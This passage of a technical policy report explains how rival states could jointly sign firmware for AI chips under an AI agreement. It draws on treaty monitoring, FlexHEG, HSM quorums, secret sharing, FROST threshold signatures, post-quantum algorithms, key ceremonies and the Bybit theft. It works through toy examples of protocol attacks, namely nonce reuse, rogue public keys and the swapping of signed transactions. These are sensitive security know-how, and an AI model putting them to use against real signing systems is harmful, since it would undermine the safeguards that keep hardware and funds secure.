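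Sandia therefore brought in an arbiter as a third party and looked for a key that none of the three would know. One idea was for each party to contribute a random key. The equipment would combine the three by exclusive-or, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if an odd number of the contributions have a 1 in that position. Anyone missing one contribution would know nothing about the result. The mathematics was sound, but Simmons reports that the designers gave up the idea over trust in the equipment, presumably because whoever built the device that combined the keys could have kept a copy of the result.

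The final design has no shared key. Each party builds its own box, puts its own private key inside, and gives everyone the public key. The boxes stand in a chain at the station. If the reading is d and the three boxes apply the operations E₁, E₂ and E₃, the station transmits

c = E₃(E₂(E₁(d))).

Anyone with the public keys can undo the three operations in reverse order and recover the message d, whose agreed format (station number, date, clock and so on) shows that it is genuine. Forging a reading takes all three private keys. A party that deliberately leaks its own key, hoping to disown an embarrassing message, lets others imitate only one of the three boxes. The parties can use different algorithms or key lengths.

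Simmons also considered what happens if the host and the arbiter conspire against the monitor. They still cannot forge a message that the monitor would believe, because they lack its key. The monitor might find that nobody else accepts its evidence, but this leaves it no worse off than in the second design. *Verification of Treaty Compliance* (Simmons, 1983) had already described the chain as the fourth "and hopefully final" version. His 1988 journal article, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, states most clearly that each participant needs to trust only the part it supplied, and that no group short of all the parties can produce a forgery that escapes detection.

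The chain is an n-of-n scheme, so every party must sign, and the guarantee depends on that. A 2-of-3 rule would keep the station running if one box failed, but it would also let any two parties forge evidence against the third. A state that expects its rivals to combine against it should want its own signature to be required, whatever the size of the quorum.

Simmons's 1988 article assumes that the data acquisition system already works, and considers only deception that manipulates the data. This limit matters more for AI chips than for seismometers. A seismometer is fairly simple, and both sides can examine it before they lower it into the ground. On an AI chip, firmware does the measuring, so three honest signers could still certify a false count. Using the idea for AI chips would therefore mean applying it to both the reports and the firmware that produces them.

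### What the test-ban network does

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, but its International Monitoring System has stations worldwide that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. The system's security follows Simmons's second design more closely than the chain. Draelos's 1996 paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. A second paper by Draelos, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, extended this recommendation to operators' commands to stations and also recommended tamper protection for the sensors.

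Sandia National Laboratories' slides *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describe the arrangement. A security token at each station generates the station's key pair. The station sends the public key to a certificate authority through a portal run by the treaty organisation's Provisional Technical Secretariat, and the authority issues a certificate. The station then signs each frame of data. The International Data Centre and the member states' centres can check the signatures, and the International Data Centre excludes data that fails the check from event detection. Revocation lists record when each certificate was valid.

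Commands sent to a station follow the same rules. The station must authenticate every remote command before acting on it, and a single international body, the secretariat, authorises the important ones, such as calibrating a detector or changing a key. These are the nearest thing in the network to a firmware update.

In the test-ban network, a single key signs each station's data, so whoever controlled a station's token could sign false readings. The equipment sits in a locked vault or building with an intrusion switch, whose status is sent with the data. The risk is tolerable because analysts also compare each station's signal with its usual background and with the rest of the network. An explosion shakes the ground at many stations in many countries, so a false reading at one would disagree with the others. AI chips can't be cross-checked this way, because a training run in A leaves no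 trace on chips in B. An agreement on AI would therefore have to rely more on its signatures than the test-ban network does.

States can at least partly divide the power to certify a station's key. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes a project begun in 1999 for an unnamed organisation that monitors the environment for governments that may not trust each other. Its policy-makers wanted a significant number of countries to share in the trust, and ruled that no one individual should control any part of the system on which trust depended.

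The designers studied threshold signatures and rejected them. Several governments wanted the US Digital Signature Standard because its keys could sign but not encrypt, which avoided trouble over export controls, and nobody then had a practical threshold version of that standard. Researchers had also shown that in some threshold schemes of the time, two colluding participants could forge a signature whatever the intended quorum. The organisation settled for an administrative quorum instead. Several operators had to request the same certificate before the authority would issue it, but the authority signed with an ordinary key. This protected against a dishonest operator but offered less protection against someone who took control of the authority's server and could use the key directly.

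Cryptographers have since produced practical threshold versions of the common signature standards, so the technical objection from 1999 mostly no longer applies. Sharing responsibility is probably still expensive, however. Crawford and Chadwick counted at least six contractors around the world working on the specification of the authentication system alone.

Work also continued on the original dispute between host and monitor. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a device that checks that data came from genuine monitoring equipment, signs it and passes it to the host. The host can review the data and, if necessary, redact it before forwarding it to the monitor. The monitor can still confirm that the data it receives is authentic. Data centre owners with commercial or military secrets would want something similar.

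### FlexHEG

Three 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, contain the fullest proposal for joint signing on AI chips. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned them. The central component is a guarantee processor, a small security chip on or beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It can produce verifiable statements about what the AI chip has done and will do, and stop computations that break the rules. A rule might forbid training a model above a certain size unless the model has passed agreed safety tests.

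In Aarne and Petrie's design, a set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, would control those rules. The factory would install each approver's public key in the guarantee processor while assembling the device, and the processor would then accept new firmware, including new rules, only if every approver had signed it. Petrie and Aarne's technical report supplies the code that counts the signatures. Updates would expire after a few months, but if the approvers could not agree on a new version, a smaller number of them could extend the old one.

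Aarne and Petrie think the main benefit of requiring several states to sign is that the agreement becomes hard to leave suddenly. A state cannot change the rules on its chips alone. It can start making chips without guarantee processors, but this takes time, which gives the others a chance to react. A country that is strong militarily but falling behind in AI would also have a lasting say over how its rivals use AI, which might make it less tempted to attack while it still has the military advantage. Smaller states could share an approver's place as a bloc.

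Requiring several states to sign also has drawbacks, many of which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Because every approver holds a veto, the rules can be no stricter than the approver least worried about AI will accept, and each additional approver slows the negotiations. They also describe a worse case, in which one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then withholds its signature from any change that would help the others catch up. A requirement meant to prevent any state from gaining an advantage would then help that state keep one. They concede that even the possibility of this might make a binding ruleset unacceptable to some important states.

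For this reason they think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. Chips would report what they had done but would not block anything, so a state that caught its rival cheating could abandon the limits the same day. Their simple two-player model gives fairly good grounds for optimism about agreements in general. If each side values winning the AI race at about one and a half times the present balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, a 10% risk of catastrophe in an open race could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. The estimate leaves out a great deal, including disagreement about the size of the risk.

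Joint signing is useful in both versions, because a verification agreement still needs trustworthy firmware. The veto is less dangerous where the firmware only reports, since a deadlock would leave everyone with the old firmware, which would be less of a problem as long as it kept working.

The approvers also have to know that the factory installed the right keys. A dishonest factory could build processors that display the approvers' public keys but also accept signatures from a hidden one. Aarne and Petrie propose putting inspectors and cameras in the factories, testing devices independently and assigning finished devices to customers at random. They would also examine about one device in a thousand in detail, including by imaging the chip. If n devices are bad and inspectors sample a fraction p of all devices, the chance of picking at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a sampling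 rate of one in a thousand, this is 63% for a thousand bad devices but only 1% for ten. This is a serious gap, because Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

For states that cannot agree on a common design, Aarne and Petrie suggest an arrangement much like Simmons's chain. Each of two blocs designs and makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, every device contains both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc can use a backdoor in its own processor, because the outputs would then differ and the device would lock. Countries outside both blocs can rely on the device as long as they believe that the blocs will not collude. This would raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5% of the chip's price to 10%. The two processors also need a mechanism to compare them and an enclosure that both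 blocs trust, whereas Simmons's boxes shared only a cable. They suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Requiring many signatures is also the wrong rule for some uses of the keys. If a chip needed a signed operating licence to keep running, requiring all the approvers to sign would let any one of them shut down a rival's data centres. Aarne and Petrie would accept a licence from any one of the major states, so a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. An agreement could reasonably require every signature to change what a chip does but only one to keep it working.

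### Other plans, and governments

An agreement might well begin without joint signing. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to adopt a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology. Existing security modules come with their makers' keys, so the first version would probably still rely on a single signer, which joint signing is supposed to replace, at least until new chips were ready.

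Several other plans also depend on firmware. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking limits on AI training, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, would have firmware on each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory for inspectors to examine later. Whoever signs that firmware could issue a version that skips the snapshots, so rivals would need some solution to the custody problem before they could use the proposal. A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues divides verification into six layers that draw on built-in chip features, separate monitoring devices and people, including whistleblowers, so a state that distrusted the signer would have other evidence. The network recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed goes furthest in reducing reliance on the signer.

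Governments have been involved in joint custody mainly by funding research. The US Department of Energy paid for Simmons's work, and ARIA commissioned the FlexHEG reports, but funding a study does not mean offering its design to a rival. In the text of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes, the commerce secretary consults three other members of the US cabinet, the secretaries of state, defense and energy, before requiring a security mechanism on exported chips.

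## Four ways to divide the power to sign

Rival states that agree to sign firmware together must choose how to enforce the agreement. A hardware security module (HSM) can store the whole key and use it only after enough people present credentials. Alternatively, each state can keep a share of the key, and the states can combine their shares when they need to sign. With threshold signing, the states use their shares to compute a signature without ever assembling the key. Finally, each state can sign with its own key, and the chip can count the signatures. All four methods can enforce a rule such as requiring approval from 3 of 5 states, but they require the states to trust different machines.

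### An HSM that counts credentials

In VeriSign's 2008 plan for the DNS root key, a removable, tamper-resistant cartridge would have held the private key. The twelve organisations would have held green plastic keys, each with a chip that contained a serial number but no private key material. To sign something, the organisations' representatives would insert their green keys one at a time into a number pad and type their PINs. Once the HSM had counted enough green keys, the cartridge would sign what the attached computer sent it. The operator would set the threshold and the list of green keys, at most 16, when first preparing the cartridge.

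The HSM could copy one cartridge to another, encrypting the key on the way, and the copy would require the same number of green keys. VeriSign was willing to give copies to some of the organisations if they could store them securely. Rival states might also want copies, so that nobody could stop all signing by seizing the only cartridge. But every copy contains the whole key. A state with a copy in its own laboratory could spend years trying to open it, and VeriSign warned that tamper-resistant hardware is not tamper-proof.

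The states therefore have to trust the HSM's maker to have written firmware that counts correctly and to have left no other way in. They also have to trust the people who guard the HSM and the computer that sends it files. HSM makers normally sign their own firmware updates, which raises the same custody problem again, because a government could order a maker under its law to sign a version that skips the count.

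An HSM quorum is attractive because nothing else has to change. The HSM produces an ordinary signature with an algorithm the chip already accepts, and a state can replace its representative by registering a new credential. But because the signature is ordinary, it doesn't show which representatives took part in the signing.

### Rebuilding a key from shares

With secret sharing, no single box has to hold the key all the time. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. To let any two of three parties recover a key, a dealer draws a line whose height at x = 0 is the key. Parties 1, 2 and 3 get the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 respectively. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by that prime counts. Real schemes use primes of more than 70 digits, but with the prime 17 the sums are easy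 to check by hand.

Suppose the key is 5 and the dealer picks the line 5 + 3x. The shares are 8, 11 and 14. Parties 1 and 2 can see that the line falls by 3 from x = 2 to x = 1, so one more step takes it from 8 to 5 at x = 0. This is the same as calculating 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, and the multipliers 2 and −1 are the parties' weights. Parties 2 and 3 would use the weights 3 and −2, and 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 is also 5. The weights depend only on who takes part, so they can be public.

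Party 1 alone knows only that the line has height 8 at x = 1. Exactly one such line leads to each of the 17 possible keys, so the share rules out none of them. The dealer uses a parabola to require three parties instead of two, and a curve of degree k − 1 to require k parties.

The key is very safe while nobody is using it. But the dealer knows the key at the start, and the computer that combines the shares rebuilds it at every signing. If the dealer or the computer's owner keeps a copy, they can sign alone from then on.

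A dishonest party can also gain by speaking last. Suppose party 1 announces its share, 8. Party 2, whose share is 11, can now work out that the key is 5. It then announces 12 instead of 11. Party 1 calculates 2 × 8 − 12 = 4, which is the wrong key, while party 2 has the real one. In an extension called verifiable secret sharing, the dealer publishes values that anyone can use to check a share. This would expose the false 12, but party 2 would still know the key.

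The parties could combine their shares inside an HSM, but they would still have to trust the HSM. Secret sharing is better suited to backups, which are rarely needed, and the operator of the DNS root key uses it that way. Rivals who need to sign firmware every few months would have to rebuild the key in front of each other each time.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

A threshold signature avoids that moment of exposure. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify one such protocol in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, which the Internet Research Task Force published as RFC 9591. FROST divides the work of making a Schnorr signature among several parties, so it helps to see first how one person makes one.

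The private key is a number s, and the public key is gˢ, where g is a fixed public number. With numbers of realistic size, nobody has published a practical way for today's computers to get from gˢ back to s. To sign, the owner picks a nonce r, here a secret random number for one use only, and computes R = gʳ. Hashing R, the public key and the message together gives a number c, the challenge. The signature consists of R and

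z = r + c × s.

A verifier, who knows neither r nor s, checks that gᶻ equals R × (gˢ)ᶜ. Because z is a sum, several people can each compute part of it.

They first need shares of a key that none of them has seen. In joint key generation, each party acts as the dealer for its own line, and everyone adds up the values they receive. Party 1 might choose 2 + 4x, party 2 might choose 9 + x, and party 3 might choose 11 + 15x. Modulo 17, these lines add up to 5 + 3x, the same line as before. Party 1 receives the heights of the three lines at x = 1, which are 6, 10 and 9, and adds them to get its share, 8. The key is 5, but no party or machine has calculated it.

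Now parties 1 and 2 sign a message. They pick the nonces 6 and 9, and suppose that the challenge is 4. Each multiplies the challenge by its weight and its share, then adds its nonce:

Party 1: 6 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 70, which is 2 modulo 17.

Party 2: 9 + 4 × (−1) × 11 = −35, which is 16 modulo 17.

These partial signatures add up to 18, which is 1 modulo 17. A single owner with the key 5 and the nonce 15 would have calculated 15 + 4 × 5 = 35, which is also 1. A verifier could check the result using g = 8 modulo 103, because the powers of 8 then repeat every 17 steps. The public key is 8⁵ = 14, and R is 8¹⁵ = 66. Both 8¹ and 66 × 14⁴ equal 8, so the verifier accepts the signature, but it cannot tell whether one person signed or two.

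This toy example omits FROST's protections, and using bigger numbers would not add them. If each signer uses only one nonce per session, a dishonest signer could start many signing sessions at once and wait to see the honest signers' values of gʳ in all of them. It could then choose its own values so that the honest signers' answers combined into a signature on a message they had never approved.

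FROST prevents this by giving each signer a second nonce. In the first round, every signer picks a hiding nonce and a binding nonce and publishes g raised to the power of each. In the second round, each signer hashes the public key, the message, everyone's published values and its own number to get a binding factor. The signer's effective nonce is the hiding nonce plus the binding factor times the binding nonce. If an attacker alters the message or any published value, all the binding factors change unpredictably, and answers from different sessions can no longer be combined.

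Signers must never use a nonce twice. If party 1 reuses the nonce 6 when the challenge is 5, its partial signature is 6 + 5 × 2 × 8 = 86, which is 1 modulo 17. Subtracting the earlier partial signature, 2, gives −1, or 16, which is twice party 1's share. Anyone who saw both partial signatures can work out that the share is 8. A state that restores its signing device from a backup must therefore make sure that it does not also restore old nonces. Connolly and colleagues also forbid deriving the nonces from the message, as ordinary Ed25519 signatures do, because in a joint protocol this too can reveal the key.

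FROST tolerates up to k − 1 corrupt signers and a corrupt coordinator, the party that passes messages between the signers and adds up their answers. The coordinator learns no secrets but can stop the signing. The signers can do without one by sending all messages directly to each other. Each state still has to trust its own equipment and the process that created the shares. For that process, Connolly and colleagues describe only a dealer, who must choose good random numbers, keep them confidential and delete them afterwards. Their specification leaves out joint key generation, so rivals would need another protocol to create the key together.

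If a signer drops out halfway through a FROST signing, the attempt fails. Suppose three of five parties must sign, and parties 1, 2 and 3 start. If party 3 sends an invalid partial signature, party 4 can't take its place, because the weights, binding factors and challenge all depend on who started. The coordinator can identify party 3 by checking each partial signature separately, and the parties then start again without it, using new nonces. A refusal to answer is harder to deal with, because FROST can't distinguish it from a broken connection, and a state could blame the network. A wrapper protocol called ROAST ensures that a willing quorum eventually finishes.

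FROST works only if the chip can verify a Schnorr-type signature. Two of its variants produce signatures that pass an ordinary Ed25519 or Ed448 check, but many chips, including those built on Caliptra, verify ECDSA instead. ECDSA requires dividing by the nonce, which several signers can't do by simply adding their partial results. Threshold protocols for ECDSA exist, and cryptocurrency companies rely on them, but they are complicated and few people had checked them. In August 2023, the security company Fireblocks disclosed flaws in several popular ones that could let a single dishonest participant extract the whole key.

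Replacing a signer also doesn't guarantee that its old share becomes useless. The remaining parties can create new shares of the same key by adding a line that passes through zero. If they add 6x, the shares 8, 11 and 14 become 14, 6 and 15, and parties 1 and 2 still get 2 × 14 − 6 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. An old share does not work with a new one, but two old shares still rebuild the key. If a state leaves, the others have to delete their old shares, but none can prove to a rival that it has kept no copy.

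### A chip that counts signatures

With separate signatures there is nothing to divide. Each state creates its own key, on its own equipment, and the rule lives in the chip. The short program that Petrie and Aarne propose for FlexHEG takes the firmware, a list of signatures with the names of their signers, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. It hashes the firmware and starts with an empty list of approvals. For each signature it does the following:

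1. If the name is not on the authorised list, skip the signature.
2. If the name is already on the list of approvals, skip the signature.
3. Check the signature against the firmware's hash, using that signer's public key. If it is valid, add the name to the list of approvals.
4. If the list of approvals now has k names, accept the firmware.

The program rejects the firmware if it runs out of signatures before counting approvals from k states. Suppose k is 3 and an update arrives with two signatures from state A, one from an unknown party, a faulty one from B and one from C. The chip counts A once, skips the unknown party's signature, finds B's invalid and counts C. That makes two approvals, so it rejects the update. If B then attaches a correct signature, the chip will accept the update even if the faulty one comes first in the list. An attacker therefore can't block an update by attaching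 a bad signature in B's name.

The program takes the authorised list and k as inputs, so the chip must keep them where an attacker can't change them. The program also checks for duplicates by comparing names rather than keys. If a dishonest factory registered the same public key under two names, one state would count twice, so the states should check that all the keys on the list are different.

An update can change the authorised list, k, or the program itself. A quorum that can sign any update can therefore expel the other states or give one state sole control. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for an update to the whole system than for a small change to a setting within an agreed range.

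Separate signatures also leave a record, so a state that has signed something can't plausibly deny it. Proving that a state has *not* signed something is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the state's private key.

Caliptra's two signatures are the nearest equivalent in a design for commercial chips. According to CHIPS Alliance, the chip's permanent code first checks the vendor's and the owner's public keys against its fuses and rejects any key that the vendor has revoked. Then it checks the vendor's and the owner's signatures on a signed header, which leads to a table of contents with the hashes of the firmware. If both signatures pass, it then checks the firmware against those hashes and compares the version number with the rollback counter. In k-of-n terms this is 2 of 2, but the signers have fixed roles,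 so a second vendor signature cannot replace the owner's.

Anyone with vendor-signed firmware can bypass the owner's check if the chip maker has left the fuses for the owner's hash blank. The chip then takes the owner's public key from the firmware package, so they can add their own key and owner signature. The chip includes a hash of the owner's key in its attestations, so a verifier could notice the substitution, but only afterwards. A state that relies on the owner's signature should make sure its key's hash is in the fuses before it uses the chips.

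### Which method suits a few rival states

| Method | Changes needed in the chip | Whether outsiders can see who signed | Replacing a signer | Need to meet or communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM quorum | None | Only from logs or witnesses | Register a new credential | Credential holders usually meet at the HSM |
| Secret sharing | None | Only from logs or witnesses | Make new shares and delete the old ones | Shares must come together in one machine |
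| Threshold signature | None, if the chip's algorithm has a threshold version | Not from the signature | Make new shares and delete the old ones | Signers exchange messages, in two rounds for FROST |
| Separate signatures | Must store several keys and count signatures | Yes | Change the list in the chip | None, as each state can sign when it likes |

Five rival states gain little from the space savings and signer privacy for which cryptographers often recommend threshold signatures. The space savings matter with hundreds of signers, but five separate signatures take up only about 23 kilobytes even with ML-DSA-87, whose signatures are large at 4,627 bytes each. A chip can store one hash to represent all five public keys. Hiding how many people signed, and who they were, is a drawback because rivals generally want to know who approved an update.

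The better argument for separate signatures is that they require little cooperation. A state can design its own HSM, keep it in its own territory and sign without connecting to anyone. It doesn't have to run a rival's software or take part in a joint protocol where a mistake by its own engineers could reveal its share of the key. If its key leaks, the others' keys are unaffected, and everyone can tell whose key the thief is using.

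A serious weakness of separate signatures is that the list of signers is stored in the chip. If a state joins the agreement or breaks up, every chip needs a new list. With a threshold signature, the states can make new shares without changing the chips. Spare entries in the fuses would help, but someone has to decide in advance who may fill them.

The counting program must also be stored where no single state can rewrite it. If the designer puts it in firmware that the vendor alone can sign, the vendor can remove it. The safest place is the chip's permanent code, although nobody can correct a mistake there after manufacture. That risk seems acceptable because Petrie and Aarne's program is only about twenty lines long, and it is easier to examine than a threshold protocol.

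For a new chip and a handful of states, separate signatures are the better choice. Threshold signatures are more useful for existing chips that accept only one signature. Caliptra is an intermediate case, in which states could hold the owner key jointly and the chip would need one signature from the vendor and one from the group. A new chip could also combine the two methods. Each of Aarne and Petrie's blocs of smaller states could have one entry on the chip's list and use a threshold signature, so that the bloc signs only when enough of its members agree.

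### Algorithms for keys fixed in hardware

The chip's permanent code can verify only signatures made with algorithms its designers included. A data-centre chip might work for five years or more, so the states have to choose an algorithm that will stay safe that long. Recent events have made that choice harder.

RSA, a common choice for signing firmware, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so longer keys are harder to break. NIST disallowed 1,024-bit RSA keys for generating signatures after 2013. Modern firmware keys usually have at least 2,048 bits, and by standard estimates a 2,048-bit key takes about four billion times as much work to break as a 1,024-bit key. But a chip whose fuses commit it to an old 1,024-bit key cannot be switched to a longer one.

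In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies named no algorithm and did not say whether elliptic curves are affected. ECDSA and the standard versions of FROST both use elliptic curves. The Brief also quotes a National Security Agency notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

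For rival states, the secrecy is almost as bad as the weakness, because the US government knows which algorithms the two companies can attack and other governments do not. A state outside the United States would be unwise to burn an ECDSA or RSA key into a chip now without pairing it with a post-quantum signature.

Changing an algorithm later is slow even where software can do it. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* describes how the DNS root could move from RSA to ECDSA. The plan runs from 2027 to 2030 and includes almost two years of signing everything with both algorithms while computers around the world add the new key to those they trust. ICANN chose ECDSA because it is already a standard and DNS software widely supports it, although a large quantum computer could break it. A chip could go through a similar transition only if its permanent code already contained both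 algorithms.

Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for FlexHEG. The main candidate is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. It is based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA is much newer than RSA, and an AI model has already weakened HAWK, another lattice signature that NIST was considering. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model took about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, to find an attack that cut the work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The attack does not affect ML-DSA or lattice cryptography in general, but anyone who had put HAWK in a chip's permanent code would now need a new chip.

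The cautious alternative is a signature that relies only on a hash function, and Caliptra accepts one called LMS (Leighton-Micali signature). An LMS private key is a large set of one-time keys, and the public key is a single hash that represents all of them. Caliptra's version has 32,768 one-time keys, more than enough for a chip's firmware. Each signature reveals part of one one-time key. Signing two different files with the same one-time key may reveal enough for an attacker to forge a signature on a third. The HSM must therefore keep a record, called its state, of which keys it has used.

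Tracking which one-time keys have been used is easy in one HSM and difficult in several. An HSM restored from an old backup would reuse one-time keys. US federal rules for LMS therefore don't allow an HSM to export the private key, so operators give each HSM its own set of one-time keys and can't copy the key between devices as VeriSign planned. Sharing an LMS key among states would be riskier still. In a 2-of-4 arrangement, states A and B could sign one file while C and D signed another with the same one-time key. With separate signatures, each state manages its own LMS key and tracks its own one-time keys. SLH-DSA, another hash-based standard, doesn't need this tracking, but its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes long.

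ML-DSA and LMS depend on different mathematics, so a chip that required both signatures from every approver would stay secure if either scheme were broken. Caliptra already pairs ECDSA with one or the other. Checking two post-quantum signatures from each of five states would add little to a server's startup time, and requiring both looks like the best option for a chip that has to last.

States that want a threshold signature have fewer good options. Signing with ML-DSA resembles signing with Schnorr, but the result consists of many numbers that must all be small. If one is too large, it could leak information about the private key, so the signer discards the attempt and tries again. Signing takes about four attempts on average. Several signers must agree to discard an attempt without revealing its contents to each other. Shamir's shares make this harder because they are large even when the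 secret is small. Mithril, a threshold version of ML-DSA, uses short shares, according to the title of its talk in PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*.

Mithril is a candidate in a NIST project to collect and compare threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the terms in January. Each team must present a preview, then submit a full package with a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST has received 60 previews in three rounds, the last of which ended in October, but has not yet confirmed the deadlines for packages. The previews include FROST, two hash-based schemes called Haystack and TALH, and three threshold versions of ML-DSA: Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. The Mithril and TALUS teams reported that patents or pending patents may apply to their schemes, which could be a problem if one of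 the states refused to pay for a licence.

A finished standard is probably years away, since no team has submitted a package. States that want to sign jointly for existing chips before then can use threshold ECDSA, whose future is doubtful, or put an ordinary ML-DSA key in an HSM and rely on the HSM to count the approvals correctly.

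## Key ceremonies and checking what is signed

Whichever way the states divide the power to sign, they have to create keys and get the right public keys into the chips. The usual method is a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded session in which people create or use a key. At the DNS root's ceremonies, volunteers watch one organisation handle one key, whereas rival states would each have a key and expect the others to cheat. No rival states have held such a ceremony, so parts of its design have to come from working out how a participant might cheat.

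### A ceremony for rivals

Suppose five states have chosen separate signatures, and their chips will accept firmware signed by any three of the states. The table lists the steps of a possible ceremony in order.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agree on a script and publish it | IANA practice |
| Create each key on the state's own HSM, with its own randomness | Inference |
| Commit to each public key, then reveal it | Inference, from a standard cryptographic technique |
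| Sign a fresh challenge with each new key | IANA practice, adapted |
| Hash the list of public keys and read the hash aloud | IANA practice, adapted |
| Record the whole session | IANA practice, but with every state's own cameras |
| Check the hash in finished chips | Inference |

The states could copy most of the documentation IANA published for its root key ceremony on 11 February 2026. *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) provides the proposed script, an annotated copy, footage from three audit cameras and the signing logs. It also provides the signing computer's operating system and its hash, so anyone can examine the software. Each state should make its own recording of the session, because a host that owned all the cameras could edit the footage.

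IANA's checks on hardware are less useful to rival states. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) has staff compare the serial numbers of a new HSM and its tamper-evident bag with the record from an earlier acceptance test. This can reveal that a device was swapped, but not that its manufacturer was dishonest. A state that brings its own HSM has to satisfy only itself that the manufacturer is honest. It should also add randomness from a second source, such as dice, in case someone can predict the output of the HSM's generator.

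Each state would do better to create its key at home than in front of its rivals, whose cameras and antennas would be a few metres from the HSM. Even the DNS ceremonies have added a plastic shield to hide the contacts on a memory card, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers. When a key is created at home, the other states can't see how well it was made. They can tolerate this, since a weak key gives an attacker only one of the three signatures needed.

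At the meeting, each state first commits to its public key by hashing it together with a long random number and giving everyone the hash. Once all five states have shared their hashes, they reveal their keys and random numbers, and everyone recomputes the hashes to check that no state has changed its key.

This order matters most if the chip saves space by multiplying the public keys into one combined key. In the toy arithmetic used earlier for threshold signatures (powers of 8 modulo 103), suppose A announces the public key 14. B privately picks the private key 3, whose public key is 100, but announces 66. The combined key is 14 × 66 = 100 modulo 103, so B can sign for both states using its private key 3. B needed A's 14 to work out the 66, and the commitments prevent B from seeing A's key before fixing its own.

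Next, each state signs a challenge to prove that it has the private key. B would fail this test too, because it doesn't know the private key that matches 66. The test also stops B from registering a copy of C's public key as its own. IANA already requires this kind of proof from Verisign, which must use the active key to sign the sets of keys it sends. In the rivals' version, the challenge should include the signer's name and a random number from every other state, so nobody can reuse an old signature.

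The states then write down the five names, the public keys and the threshold. Each state hashes the list on its own computer, and the representatives read the hash aloud. At a DNS ceremony, a Verisign representative known to the participants may similarly read out the hash of the file to be signed, in person or over a speakerphone.

The factory puts this hash into the chips, and inspectors read it back from a random sample of finished ones. The states should draw the sample together, each committing to a number before anyone reveals theirs, because otherwise the last state to reveal its number could choose which chips the inspectors see. A state that disliked the others' numbers could still refuse to reveal its own and force a new draw. The agreement could discourage this by letting the others pick the chips whenever a state refuses. Reading back the hash would not expose the kind of hidden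 extra key described earlier.

Rivals should meet in a neutral country, so that no participant's government can keep the others out. They need to meet only to register or replace keys.

### The Bybit theft

A perfect key ceremony would not have prevented the theft of cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, on 21 February 2025. The authorised signers approved the transfer themselves, so the thieves did not need to steal their keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* put the loss at $1.46 billion and noted that major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

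At least three signers had to approve each transaction from Bybit's wallet, using a web page run by another company, Safe. Earlier that month, attackers had tricked a Safe developer and taken over the developer's workstation, which gave them access to Safe's cloud account, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. They avoided notice by working during the developer's normal hours. Investigators quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit's own systems.

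Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what happened next. The attackers, a North Korean state-sponsored group called Lazarus, changed the web page so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When a signer approved a transfer from the main wallet, the altered page set the real transaction aside, sent a different one to the signer's device, and then attached the resulting signature to the original. The substitute looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' program, which let them empty the wallet.

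Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page showed the signers the routine transfer they expected. The signers' hardware devices received the false transaction. A device that could display the transaction's details would have shown long strings of characters that are easy to mistake for the usual ones, and signers whose devices lacked that feature would have had to sign without seeing the details. One field showed an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had legitimately used the same type in January.

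Three people with three keys approved the transaction, as the quorum required. But all three relied on the same web page to see what they were signing, so the attackers had to corrupt only one system. Five governments would be just as exposed if they all received an update, a summary of the changes and a hash from one vendor. They would also find the update harder to check by eye, because a transaction has about a dozen fields and a firmware file can run to millions of bytes.

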